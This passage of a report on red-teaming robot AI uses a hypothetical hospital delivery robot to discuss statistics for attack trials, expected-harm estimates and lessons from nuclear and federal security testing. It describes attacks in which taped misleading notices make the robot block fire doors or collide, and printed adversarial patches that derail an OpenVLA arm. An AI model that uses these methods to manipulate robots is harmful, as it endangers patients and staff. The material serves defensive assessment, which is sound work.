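With $p$ at 5%, an attacker whom staff catch 2% of the time has about a 72% chance of eventually succeeding. If staff catch the attacker 20% of the time, this falls to 21%. The robot's behaviour can also affect detection. Huang and colleagues measure how sharply the arm changes direction between movements, because a smooth attack is harder to notice. They didn't test this on people, but a hospital could ask staff to watch ordinary and attacked deliveries and see how often they can tell them apart.

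Finally, the team should record how long the robot takes to return to a safe state, whether it needs help, and whether it completes the delivery afterwards.

### Expected harm

A common way to combine these results is to multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm done:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = n \times p \times c$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt causes the hazardous outcome, and $c$ is the average harm when it does. If the hazard also occurs in control trials, $p$ should be the rate in attack trials minus the rate in control trials.

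The harm needs a real unit. Severity levels won't do, because they are only an order, and level 4 is not twice as bad as level 2. Suppose the hospital uses extra days of patient care. In the earlier hypothetical test, one notice caused a collision in 3% of trials and another caused a blocked fire door in 40%. Clinicians might estimate that a collision costs 10 days on average, while a blocked door costs 0.5, because there is rarely a fire:

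| | Attempts a year | Hazard per attempt | Harm per hazard | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision notice | 10 | 3% | 10 days | 3 days |
| Fire-door notice | 10 | 40% | 0.5 days | 2 days |

The collision notice scores worse although it works far less often. But the order reverses if a blocked door means losing one day instead of half a day. Both totals grow tenfold if there are 100 attempts a year. The average also does not show the possibility of one disastrous fire. The hospital should publish the separate factors so that others can replace its guesses.

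### When the attacker responds

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises the use of this kind of formula in protecting American infrastructure against terrorism. One problem is that the three factors can depend on each other. In the earlier example, the lift-door notice worked on 25% of trips on average but on 70% of night trips. The harm from ten attempts would be 1.25 days of care if they were made at random times, but 3.5 days if an employee waited for night to make them.

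In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended expected losses as a useful first indicator. They saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and estimating the probability of an engineering failure.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, investigate their targets before striking. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%. Either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so under the standard analysis the defender would spend everything on defending against B.

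But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will try A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Defending only against B would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the defences would save 576,000. If the attacker could learn only a little about B, defending against B alone would still be best. The right defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know.

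Supporters of the formula objected that toy examples don't show the alternatives would work at full scale. That is a fair criticism of the alternatives, but one counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that the formula works in general. The product is a reasonable rough estimate for a single attack that the attacker can't adapt, but it is a poor way to choose between defences.

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox's proposed alternative was to predict the attacker's best response to each defence, then choose a defence with those responses in mind. Suppose 80% of the attacks the hospital knows about used notices and 20% used water jugs. It can afford either a strong defence against notices or weaker measures against both. The figures are invented and give the expected days of extra care per attempt:

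| Defence | Notice | Water jug | Average if attackers don't adapt | Result if they choose the worse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence against notices | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| Weaker measures against both | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.12 |

The strong defence is better if attackers keep using the same methods, but worse if they switch to jugs. Before buying a defence, the hospital should have the red team attack the robot again with that defence in place, and leave the team free to change its methods.

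### Results without an attempt rate

The number of attempts is usually the least reliable figure in the calculation. A new robot has little history, failed attacks may leave no trace, and staff might record successful ones as ordinary malfunctions. Even a complete record could quickly become a poor guide to future attempts if someone published an easy new attack.

Red-team results don't need to include the likelihood of an attack. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) assesses vulnerability, consequences and the likelihood of a threat in separate phases. A red team can estimate vulnerability and provide some evidence about consequences, for example by reporting roughly how often a hazard occurs when a visitor tries a particular attack. Without the likelihood, an attack nobody would bother to try can look as urgent as a likely one, so the report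 should also state what each attack requires.

The hospital can then work backwards from the loss it will accept. Each attempt with the collision notice causes an expected loss of 0.3 days of care, so a limit of one day a year allows about three attempts. The hospital's security staff may not know how many attempts to expect, but they can probably say whether more than three a year is plausible.

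### A model risk statement

Suppose the team tests a visitor's notice on a parked trolley in the four wards that it held back. The results could read:

> The red team tested robot software version 4.2 on the hospital's normal hardware, with all safety systems on and the usual supervisors on duty. The attacker was a passing visitor with no access to the model, who taped one misleading notice to a parked trolley and left. With the attack, the robot blocked a fire door for more than one minute, the hazard being tested, in 8 of 40 trials in quiet daytime, 20 of 40 in crowded conditions and 4 of 40 at night. With a harmless notice, it did so in 2 of 120 trials. After weighting for the hospital's traffic, the rates are 27% with the attack and 2% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the attack rate is 19% to 35% if all trials are independent, and wider if results differ between wards. Other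 plausible traffic patterns would put the estimate between 22% and 27%. Staff cleared the door within five minutes in 24 of the 32 attack trials in which the robot blocked it. These results do not estimate how often visitors will attempt the attack, and they do not cover other attacks, other hospitals or later software versions.

People will shorten this statement when they repeat it, so the team should write the short version itself: "A visitor's notice made this version of the robot block a fire door on about 27% of trips, compared with 2% for a harmless notice." Unlike "a 27% attack success rate", this version includes who attacked, what went wrong and how often it would have happened anyway.

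## How many trials support which conclusion

The hospital's risk statement gives an attack rate of 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 35%. A team calculates this range from its trials, using a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the test. Robotics papers often leave it out. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) examined 13 recent papers that followed the usual practice. They typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes the same practice. With ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark.

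### Exact confidence intervals

The formula in most textbooks adds and subtracts about two standard errors:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $n$ is the number of trials. The formula works fairly well for rates near 50% but badly near 0% or 100%, where safety results often lie. If a hazard never occurs during testing, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, however few trials the team ran. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend other methods for such cases, including the exact Clopper–Pearson interval.

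Suppose an outcome occurs $k$ times in $n$ independent trials. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a count of $k$ or lower would have only a 2.5% chance. The lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which a count of $k$ or higher would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The lower limit is 0% if $k$ is 0, and the upper limit is 100% if $k$ equals $n$. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation.

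### A patch tested in 50 trials per task

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested a printed patch on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. The attacker had some access to the model's internals but could watch only the start of a run before designing the patch. The patch was 18 cm square and stood in the workspace, roughly facing an overhead camera. The exact intervals below follow from the published success rates:

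| Task | Condition | Successes | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | No patch | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57.5% to 83.8% |
| | Patch | 6 of 50 | 12% | 4.5% to 24.3% |
| Move a tiger between bowls | No patch | 29 of 50 | 58% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| | Patch | 4 of 50 | 8% | 2.2% to 19.2% |

The success rate fell by 60 percentage points on the first task and 50 on the second. Approximate 95% intervals for these drops are 42 to 72 points and 32 to 64 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain them. The experiment had no harmless patch as a control. In the simulated tests in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, however, such a patch raised the failure rate by 16 points on average, much less than the drops here.

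The experiment therefore establishes a large effect in one set-up. All 200 trials used the same arm, the same camera position and one of two tasks. The intervals describe what would probably happen if someone repeated those tasks under the same conditions. Another 500 trials in this set-up would narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't show whether the patch works in a dim corridor or when the camera sees it from the side.

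Fifty trials per condition were also more than the main conclusion needed. If the arm had succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the patch and 1 of 10 with it, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 50. Wang and colleagues could have run the other 40 trials per condition in four more rooms and learned much more about where the attack works.

### No hazards in 60 trials

Suppose the manufacturer updates the hospital robot, and a notice that used to make it block the fire door now fails in all 60 trials. If the trials are independent and the true hazard rate is $p$, the chance of 60 clean trials is $(1-p)^{60}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

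$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

The bound is one-sided because the team only wants to know how high the rate could be. The two-sided interval from the previous formula would have an upper limit of 6.0%, so a report should state which kind it uses. A quick approximation for the one-sided bound is $3/n$.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the hazard rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
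| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A success rate can be above zero even when many attempts have all failed. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a language model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Given 128 fresh attempts at each problem, the model solved about 19% of the problems at least once.

Persistent attackers make the difference between a low rate and zero important. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

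$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At a rate of 4.9%, an employee who makes 20 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 60 clean trials can't rule out a rate of 4.9%. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 20 attempts is at most 5%, the team would need 1,169 clean trials.

Real attempts may not be independent. An employee who keeps putting the same notice in the same place may fail every time for the same reason, in which case the formula would overstate the danger. An employee who learns from each failure may be more likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

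### Trials in the same room

The 4.9% bound assumes 60 independent trials. If the team instead ran ten trials in each of six rooms, the trials would not be independent, because those in the same room share its lighting, furniture and floor. If the notice fails once in a room, it will probably fail there again, so later trials in that room add less information than the first.

Education researchers have the same problem with students in the same class. They measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if results from the same room are no more alike than results from different rooms, and 1 if each room always gives the same result. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the number of trials needed:

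$$\text{DE} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DE}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per room and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. With ten trials per room and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1+9\times0.2=2.8$. The 60 trials then carry the information of about 21, and the upper bound rises to about 13%:

| Correlation within a room | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound after 60 clean trials |
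|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 41 | 7.0% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The figures in all but the first and last rows are approximations, because the design effect describes the precision of an average and putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the formula for clean trials is only a rule of thumb. At a correlation of 0.2, more detailed models give a bound of about 9% if hazard rates vary smoothly between rooms, and about 12% if most rooms are completely safe and the rest are equally dangerous.

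The team also can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because every trial had the same outcome. It has to take a value from earlier tests in which some attacks worked. In education research, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, but nobody knows whether robots in hospital rooms are similar. A team with no good estimate can use the last row, which counts each room as a single trial. That row holds whatever the correlation is, as long as the team picked the rooms independently and at random.

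More trials in the same six rooms would help only a little. At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $6/0.2=30$ independent trials, which gives a bound of 9.5%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on collecting people's ratings of AI models, derives the same kind of ceiling. Sixty rooms with one trial each would give a bound of 4.9%.

When some attacks succeed, the team can calculate an interval by resampling whole rooms. It draws rooms at random from those it tested, allowing repeats, keeps all the trials from each one, and calculates the attack success rate. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) resampled whole videos in the same way because its 27,000 trials came from only 704 videos. The method doesn't work when no attack succeeds, since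 every resample gives 0%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, notes that methods that allow for clustering can also be unreliable when there are few clusters.

Clustering also weakens the risk statement for the trolley notice. Its 120 attacked trials came from four wards, with 30 in each. If outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.2, these trials give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens from 19% to 35% to roughly 6% to 48%. The comparison with the harmless notice is less affected, because the team ran both notices in the same wards and some of the differences between wards cancel out.

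### Retesting the attack that won the search

The attack that performs best in a search will usually look stronger than it is. Suppose the team tries 50 notices ten times each, and every notice has a true success rate of 20%. The chance that at least one notice will succeed five or more times is about 81%. If the team reported that notice's results, it would claim a success rate of at least 50% for a notice that is no better than the other 49.

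The team therefore has to stop changing the notice that did best in the search and test it again on fresh trials. The estimate should use only those trials, because adding the search results would bring back part of the error from selecting the best result. If the notice then works in 12 of 60 trials, the team should report 20%, even if its success rate in the search was higher.

Repeating each attack during the search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each chatbot attack several times, because the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. Robots' responses vary in the same way. With one trial per notice, ten of the 50 notices would succeed on average, and the team couldn't tell them apart.

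The same bias affects manufacturers. If a manufacturer tests 20 versions of its software against an attack and releases the one with the fewest failures, that version also needs fresh trials, because its good result may be partly luck.

### The cost of comparing robots

A hospital choosing between two robots may need far more trials than one that only wants to know whether an attack works. Suppose that one robot completes 60% of its deliveries under attack and the other 70%. Gao and colleagues calculate that separating them takes about 356 independent trials of each robot. This allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The standard formula is

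$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The number of trials depends mostly on the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost:

| Rates to separate | Trials per robot or condition |
|---|---|
| 12% and 72% | About 10 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
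| 65% and 70% | About 1,380 |
| 5% and 10% | About 435 |

The last row matters most for safety. One robot causes twice as many hazards as the other, but a test with 50 trials of each would usually miss the difference. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the robots are equally safe.

Matching the trials can reduce the number needed. In the invented jug test, the jug fell in 14 of 20 trap scenes and one of 20 null-trap scenes. Suppose that in the block with the null-trap fall, the jug also fell in the trap scene. Then the jug fell only in the trap scene in 13 blocks, and there were no blocks where it fell only in the null-trap scene. If the layout made no difference, the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 1 in 4,096.

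### Stopping a comparison early

A team can save trials by stopping once the answer is clear, but it can't run an ordinary statistical test after every trial and stop at the first significant result. Each test is another chance for a false alarm, so the total risk of one would exceed 5%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test called STEP that allows for these repeated looks. A team using STEP first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of error. A program then works out which scores would justify stopping at each possible number of trials, so that the total risk stays within the limit. The researchers applied STEP to recorded trials of two versions of a towel-folding policy, which had succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each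 version, depending on the maximum chosen.

STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, it needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 578 for one of the older tests. The saving over a fixed number of trials can be larger or smaller, depending on the gap between the success rates being compared. When the gap is small, STEP may not reach a decision. On a real arm, one policy put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials when distracting objects were rare, and in 59% when they were more common. Neither STEP nor the older tests could establish whether the difference was real. The researchers estimate that a confident answer would need up to 500 trials per condition.

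The number of comparisons grows quickly as robot policies are added. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and a simple correction divides the permitted risk of error among all of them, which makes each comparison harder to settle. When a pair is settled, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2026) reassigns its share of the risk to the remaining pairs. It also runs more trials on the policies that are hardest to separate. With four policies, it needed about 50% fewer physical trials than sequential tests with the simple correction. It still can't separate policies that are nearly equal, and after 5,106 trials of seven policies, it could not tell the best five apart.

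Graded scores can save trials as well. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, a test that works like a series of bets that robot 1 will outscore robot 0:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\left(1+\xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\right)$$

The stake starts at $X_0=1$. In trial $n$, the robots score $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$, each between 0 and 1, and $\xi_{n-1}$ is the share of the stake at risk, set from earlier results. If robot 1 is no better than robot 0, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can stop and declare robot 1 better if the stake reaches 20. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. But a hospital should use graded scores carefully, because a robot can have a better average score and still injure people more often.

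All three methods assume independent trials drawn from the same distribution. STEP also requires pass-or-fail results and a maximum number of trials set in advance. A team using AnyRank must decide how to divide the risk of error among the comparisons before it collects any data. Ten trials in the same room are not independent. One solution is to average each robot's results within each room and use those averages in N-SCORE, which makes the room the unit of comparison.

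Tests that can stop early show which robot is better, but they tend to overestimate the gap because a lucky run of results makes an early stop more likely. For a risk statement, the team should run a fixed number of trials or use an interval designed for early stopping.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the hospital has 40 hours for the final test of an attack. Setting up in a new room takes an hour, and each trial takes ten minutes. If $c_R$ is the cost of a new room and $c_T$ the cost of a trial, the most efficient number of trials per room is

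$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_T}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, this gives $\sqrt{6\times4}$, or about five. Each of the following plans uses the full 40 hours:

| Rooms | Trials per room | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound if no hazard occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 204 | 27 | 10.6% |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 54 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 60 | 4.9% |
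| 24 | 4 | 96 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 50 | 5.8% |

The plan with the most trials gives the weakest result. Avoiding many repeats in only a few rooms matters more than the exact number of trials per room, so a team that doesn't know the correlation could reasonably choose anywhere from four to ten trials per room. The rooms should also come from as many wards as possible, since rooms in the same ward may be similar.

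Once the robot is in a room, testing a second attack there takes fairly little extra work. In the plan with 20 rooms, the team could run one attack six times per room, for a bound of 4.9%. If it ran two attacks three times each per room, the bound for each attack would be 6.8%. If it ran two attacks and a control twice each per room, the bound for each attack would be 8.6%. The last option is usually the best of the three because it includes a control.

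Adding many more attacks is harder to justify. Each attack gets fewer trials, and the team has to allow for the chance that at least one of its bounds is wrong. For five attacks with 60 independent clean trials each, each bound rises from 4.9% to 7.4% if all five are to hold together with 95% confidence. The team should therefore compare many attacks during the search, in other rooms, and take only the best one for each attacker profile into the final test. If the hospital already has a good simulation, SureSim, Badithela and colleagues' method for combining simulated and physical trials, may narrow the final intervals further.

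How the team should divide its trials also depends on the claim. Ten attacked trials and ten controls in one room may be enough to show that an attack is possible, if the effect is large. Estimating how often the attack works across the hospital requires many rooms, with few repeats in each. The team should settle the division before the final test begins, because moving trials to whichever attack is doing best would turn the test back into a search for attacks.

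## What physical security assessors have learned

Security assessors have staged mock attacks on nuclear plants and government buildings for decades. Robot red teams can learn from them who should play the attacker, how much warning of a test to give, what to write down and what to do after a failure.

### Detection, delay and response

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed a popular method for judging the security of such sites, according to *Resilience-Based Performance Measures for Next-Generation Systems Security Engineering* (Williams, Adams and colleagues, 2021). Mary Lynn Garcia, a Sandia engineer, later set it out in a textbook. The method treats an attack as a race in which sensors or people have to detect the intruder, barriers slow the intruder down, and guards have to arrive before the intruder finishes.

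Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, part of a Sandia training course, defines a site's effectiveness against one route as

$$P_E = P_I \times P_N, \qquad P_I = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{c}(1-d_i)$$

$P_I$, the probability of interruption, is the chance that guards confront the intruder in time. $P_N$, the probability of neutralisation, is the chance that guards who arrive in time then stop the intruder. $d_i$ is the chance of detection at point $i$ on the route. Point $c$ is the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time, so later alarms don't count towards $P_I$.

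Suppose a thief breaks into the hospital at night to copy the robot's model, and the guards need five minutes to reach the storeroom:

| Point on the route | Chance of detection | Time the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outer door | 50% | 9 minutes |
| Corridor camera | 40% | 8 minutes |
| Storeroom door | 80% | 6 minutes |
| Robot's casing | 90% | 3 minutes |

The critical detection point is the storeroom door, so $P_I = 1 - 0.5\times0.6\times0.2 = 94\%$. If guards who arrive in time catch the thief 80% of the time, $P_E$ is about 75%.

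If the guards take seven minutes, an alarm at the storeroom door comes too late. $P_I$ falls to 70% and $P_E$ to 56%, although every sensor works as well as before. A perfect alarm on the robot's casing wouldn't help in either case.

The site's overall score is the score of its weakest route. If the thief can instead climb through a storeroom window with a single sensor that works 60% of the time, the score is at most $0.6\times0.8=48\%$, however good the doors are.

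These scores look more precise than they are. Matter's slides describe calculating $P_I$ and $P_N$ in separate models and multiplying them as a "now-discredited" method. The course used it because fully simulating each attack was impractical in class. Both numbers have to describe the same attack and the same response. Suppose a lone guard would reach the thief in time on 90% of nights and catch the thief on 40% of those, while a full team would arrive in time on 40% of nights and catch the thief on 90% of those. Either response stops the thief on 36% of nights. An analyst who multiplied the lone guard's 90% chance of arriving in time by the team's 90% chance of catching the thief would report 81%.

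Williams and colleagues, who also work at Sandia, criticise the assumption that detection, delay and response are independent. In the hospital example, if all the sensors share a power supply that fails one night in ten, $P_I$ falls from 94% to about 85%. The researchers simulated an invented nuclear plant and cut its power and data links at random. When a junction box lost power, the control room stopped receiving signals from every sensor connected to that box.

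### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tests a plant's whole defense in "force-on-force" exercises. A mock attack team tries to reach a reactor's safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. The NRC has run these exercises regularly since 1991. A 2005 law requires them at least every three years, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a report by the Congressional Research Service.

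An inspection has three stages, as NRC staff explained in a 2026 paper:

1. **Planning week.** Inspectors tour the plant, study its defence plan, work through attacks in tabletop drills and write the scenarios.
2. **A gap of two weeks, or three from 2027.** The attack team rehearses. The plant prepares the exercise and can object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat, the attacker it has to be able to defeat.
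3. **Exercise week.** The two sides fight with blanks and laser equipment that registers hits, and the inspectors judge the result.

The attackers come from two teams that the nuclear industry manages. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, runs one, and the energy companies Entergy and NextEra run the other. Inspectors and advisers from US Special Operations Command oversee both teams to make sure they are well prepared and have no conflict of interest.

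Nuclear plants know in advance that an exercise is coming. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, this is partly for safety and partly because the plant needs two sets of guards, one for the exercise and one to protect the site during it. The schedule is not public, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. The warning makes a good result weaker evidence than a bad one, because guards who win after weeks of notice might do worse on an ordinary night, while guards who lose would probably do no better.

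Inspectors call an exercise effective if the guards protect the chosen equipment, and ineffective if the attackers simulate destroying or disabling all of it. If something unusual badly distorts the result, they call the exercise indeterminate. This can happen even when the guards win, for example if they use methods that aren't in the plant's defence plan. A robot trial should likewise be called indeterminate if an engineer happens to walk past and moves the robot away from the fire door.

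The nuclear plants' owners and their critics have long disagreed about who should run these exercises. Lyman (2026), who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, gives the critics' side in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. By 1998, the mock attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. The NRC cancelled the programme that summer, then reinstated it after staff who objected went to the press. The industry proposed running the exercises itself while the NRC watched, but the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular.

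Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10% of plants a year, down from 47%. Security has probably improved a great deal, but the two figures come from different tests because the design basis threat and the attack teams have both changed. Lyman recalls that the NRC supplied the attackers in the 1990s, but according to the NRC's backgrounder, plant operators used guards from their own and other sites, along with state police.

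In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners adopted much of what the industry had asked for. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), plants will have a larger role in writing scenarios, and inspectors will describe results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will watch an exercise that the plant runs instead of running its own. The staff's proposals would also have cut annual inspection time from 287 hours to between 149 and 170, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

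The NRC (2026) defends the new process on the grounds that it still reviews and approves the scenarios. But its own staff paper lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest: an independent attack team, standard equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes. None of them applies when the NRC only watches a plant's exercise. The staff also report that exercises still expose weaknesses that inspectors can't easily find in a plant's written plans. Comparing failure rates in NRC-run and plant-run exercises would show how much independence matters, but neither side cites such a comparison.

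### Unannounced tests at government buildings

A covert test shows how people behave on an ordinary day, because they get no warning of it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, runs such tests on building security. *Federal Facility Security* (Marroni, 2024) describes tests in early 2024 in which GAO investigators tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife past the guards at 14 federal buildings. They put each item in a bag with things such as clothes and an umbrella. The guards worked under contract to the Federal Protective Service, which also tests them. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) gives the results of both sets of tests.

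GAO later tested security at 30 Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities (*Facility Security*, 2026). Investigators carried in a multi-tool with an illegally long blade. They also sat in waiting rooms for five minutes drinking a non-alcoholic liquid from a bottle labelled vodka, and tried to enter areas closed to the public.

| Test | Failures |
|---|---|
| Federal buildings, GAO's tests | Guards missed the item in 13 of 27 tests |
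| Federal buildings, the guard agency's own tests, 2020 to 2023 | Guards missed the item in about half of 488 tests |
| Veterans' facilities, blade | Staff missed it at 30 of 30 sites |
| Veterans' facilities, apparent drinking | Staff did not step in in 25 of 26 tests |
| Veterans' facilities, closed areas | Investigators got in at 8 of 16 sites |

GAO chose sites that varied in location, size and risk level rather than picking them at random, and it warns that the results don't apply to all facilities. The exact 95% interval for 14 detections in 27 tests is 32% to 71%, but it would describe federal buildings in general only if GAO had drawn them at random and tested each one once. The results do show that the weakness exists in many different places. If most veterans' facilities would have caught the blade, GAO would have been very unlikely to choose 30 that didn't.

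The blade result also reflects the buildings more than the staff. Only two of the 30 sites had metal detectors, which the department doesn't require, so staff at most sites had little chance of finding a knife inside a backpack. At one of those two sites, the detector wasn't in use, and at the other it sounded an alarm but nobody questioned or searched the investigator. A single failure rate doesn't distinguish missing safeguards from ignored alarms, though the two need different fixes.

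The results for closed areas need more caution. Investigators were looking for weaknesses and tried doors when they saw an opportunity, so the figure of half is not an estimate of how many such areas are open. It is still useful to know that locked doors stopped the investigators at five sites and staff stopped them at only two.

### Records that hide the cause

The Federal Protective Service had run hundreds of tests, but its records made them hard to learn from. GAO had to exclude 41 of 529 records, for example because the written account didn't support the stated result or didn't describe a test with a prohibited item. Testers had marked similar outcomes as a pass in some places and a fail in others. GAO could use the remaining records to count results, but not to work out which items guards missed most often.

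The recorded reason for failure was "human factor" in more than 80% of the cases, but the written accounts often described a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a guard who found the item but told nobody. Training after a failure was also inconsistent. Some guards who had missed a mock explosive trained on detecting explosives, while others trained on searching sensitive parts of the body.

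GAO recommended better records, training that matches the cause, and regular analysis of the results. The government agreed, but GAO still listed all of them as open after reviewing the agency's May 2026 updates.

The guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items in the same four years. That figure can't show how well they screen visitors, because nobody knows how many items they missed. A manufacturer's count of the attacks its robot has resisted would have the same problem.

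### Threats and vulnerabilities

Roger Johnston, a security researcher, thinks that assessors often look for the wrong thing. His team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had assessed hundreds of security devices and systems by 2004, according to *Effective Vulnerability Assessments* (Johnston, 2004). His later essay, *Being Vulnerable to the Threat of Confusing Threats with Vulnerabilities* (Johnston, 2010), distinguishes threat assessments from vulnerability assessments. The first try to predict who might attack, what they want and how likely they are to try, while the second look for specific weaknesses that an attacker could use.

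A thief who wants the medicine on the robot's tray is a threat to the hospital, while the fact that the robot follows any printed notice that addresses it by name is a vulnerability. The thief could exploit this vulnerability, but so could a teenager playing a prank or an employee with a grudge. Fixing it would protect the hospital from all three, including any it had not thought of. Johnston therefore considers vulnerabilities more important to understand than threats. They are also easier to study, because assessors can examine the robot but can only guess at the attackers.

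Johnston also warns against confusing a feature with a vulnerability. A corridor open to visitors is only a feature until someone describes an attack that uses it. An assessor who lists the corridor as the problem will probably recommend closing it, while one who reports that a visitor can tape a notice where the robot will read it might suggest a locked noticeboard.

In Johnston's view, a genuine vulnerability assessment finds dozens or hundreds of specific weaknesses, many of them cheap to fix. A short table of threats with invented scores suggests that someone has done a threat assessment and mislabeled it. A site cannot meaningfully "pass" a vulnerability assessment, because nobody can prove that they have found every weakness. The assessment is also not meant to catch staff making mistakes, which is another reason to distrust a database full of "human factor" entries.

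Johnston lists "red team" exercises, along with checklists and compliance audits, among the tools that usually find few vulnerabilities because they don't encourage people to think like an attacker. The Belfer Center's *Why Security Fails* is similarly critical of checklists and design basis threats. The NRC staff's experience suggests that Johnston goes too far, since their exercises keep finding weaknesses that aren't obvious on paper. Johnston's essay also has no data comparing the methods. But an exercise can only expose weaknesses that its scenarios involve. A robot team that starts with 120 trials of one notice will learn a lot about that notice, but the trials won't reveal unrelated problems such as a loose cable beside the charging station.

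Johnston's advice works less well for adversarial patches than for notices and cables. Patches exploit a weakness spread throughout a learned model, so the team can't list every pattern that would fool it, and there is no cheap repair. For these attacks, measuring how often they succeed matters more than compiling a long list of them.

### What carries over to robots

The idea of a critical detection point is useful for robots. Suppose a visitor tapes up a misleading notice 50 minutes before the robot arrives. Every ten minutes a member of staff walks past, with a 20% chance of questioning the notice. Checking and removing it takes 15 minutes, so only the first three people to walk past can act in time, and the chance that someone removes it is $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. If genuine notices carried a phone number and this cut the 15 minutes to five, a fourth person could act in time, and the chance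 would rise to 59%.

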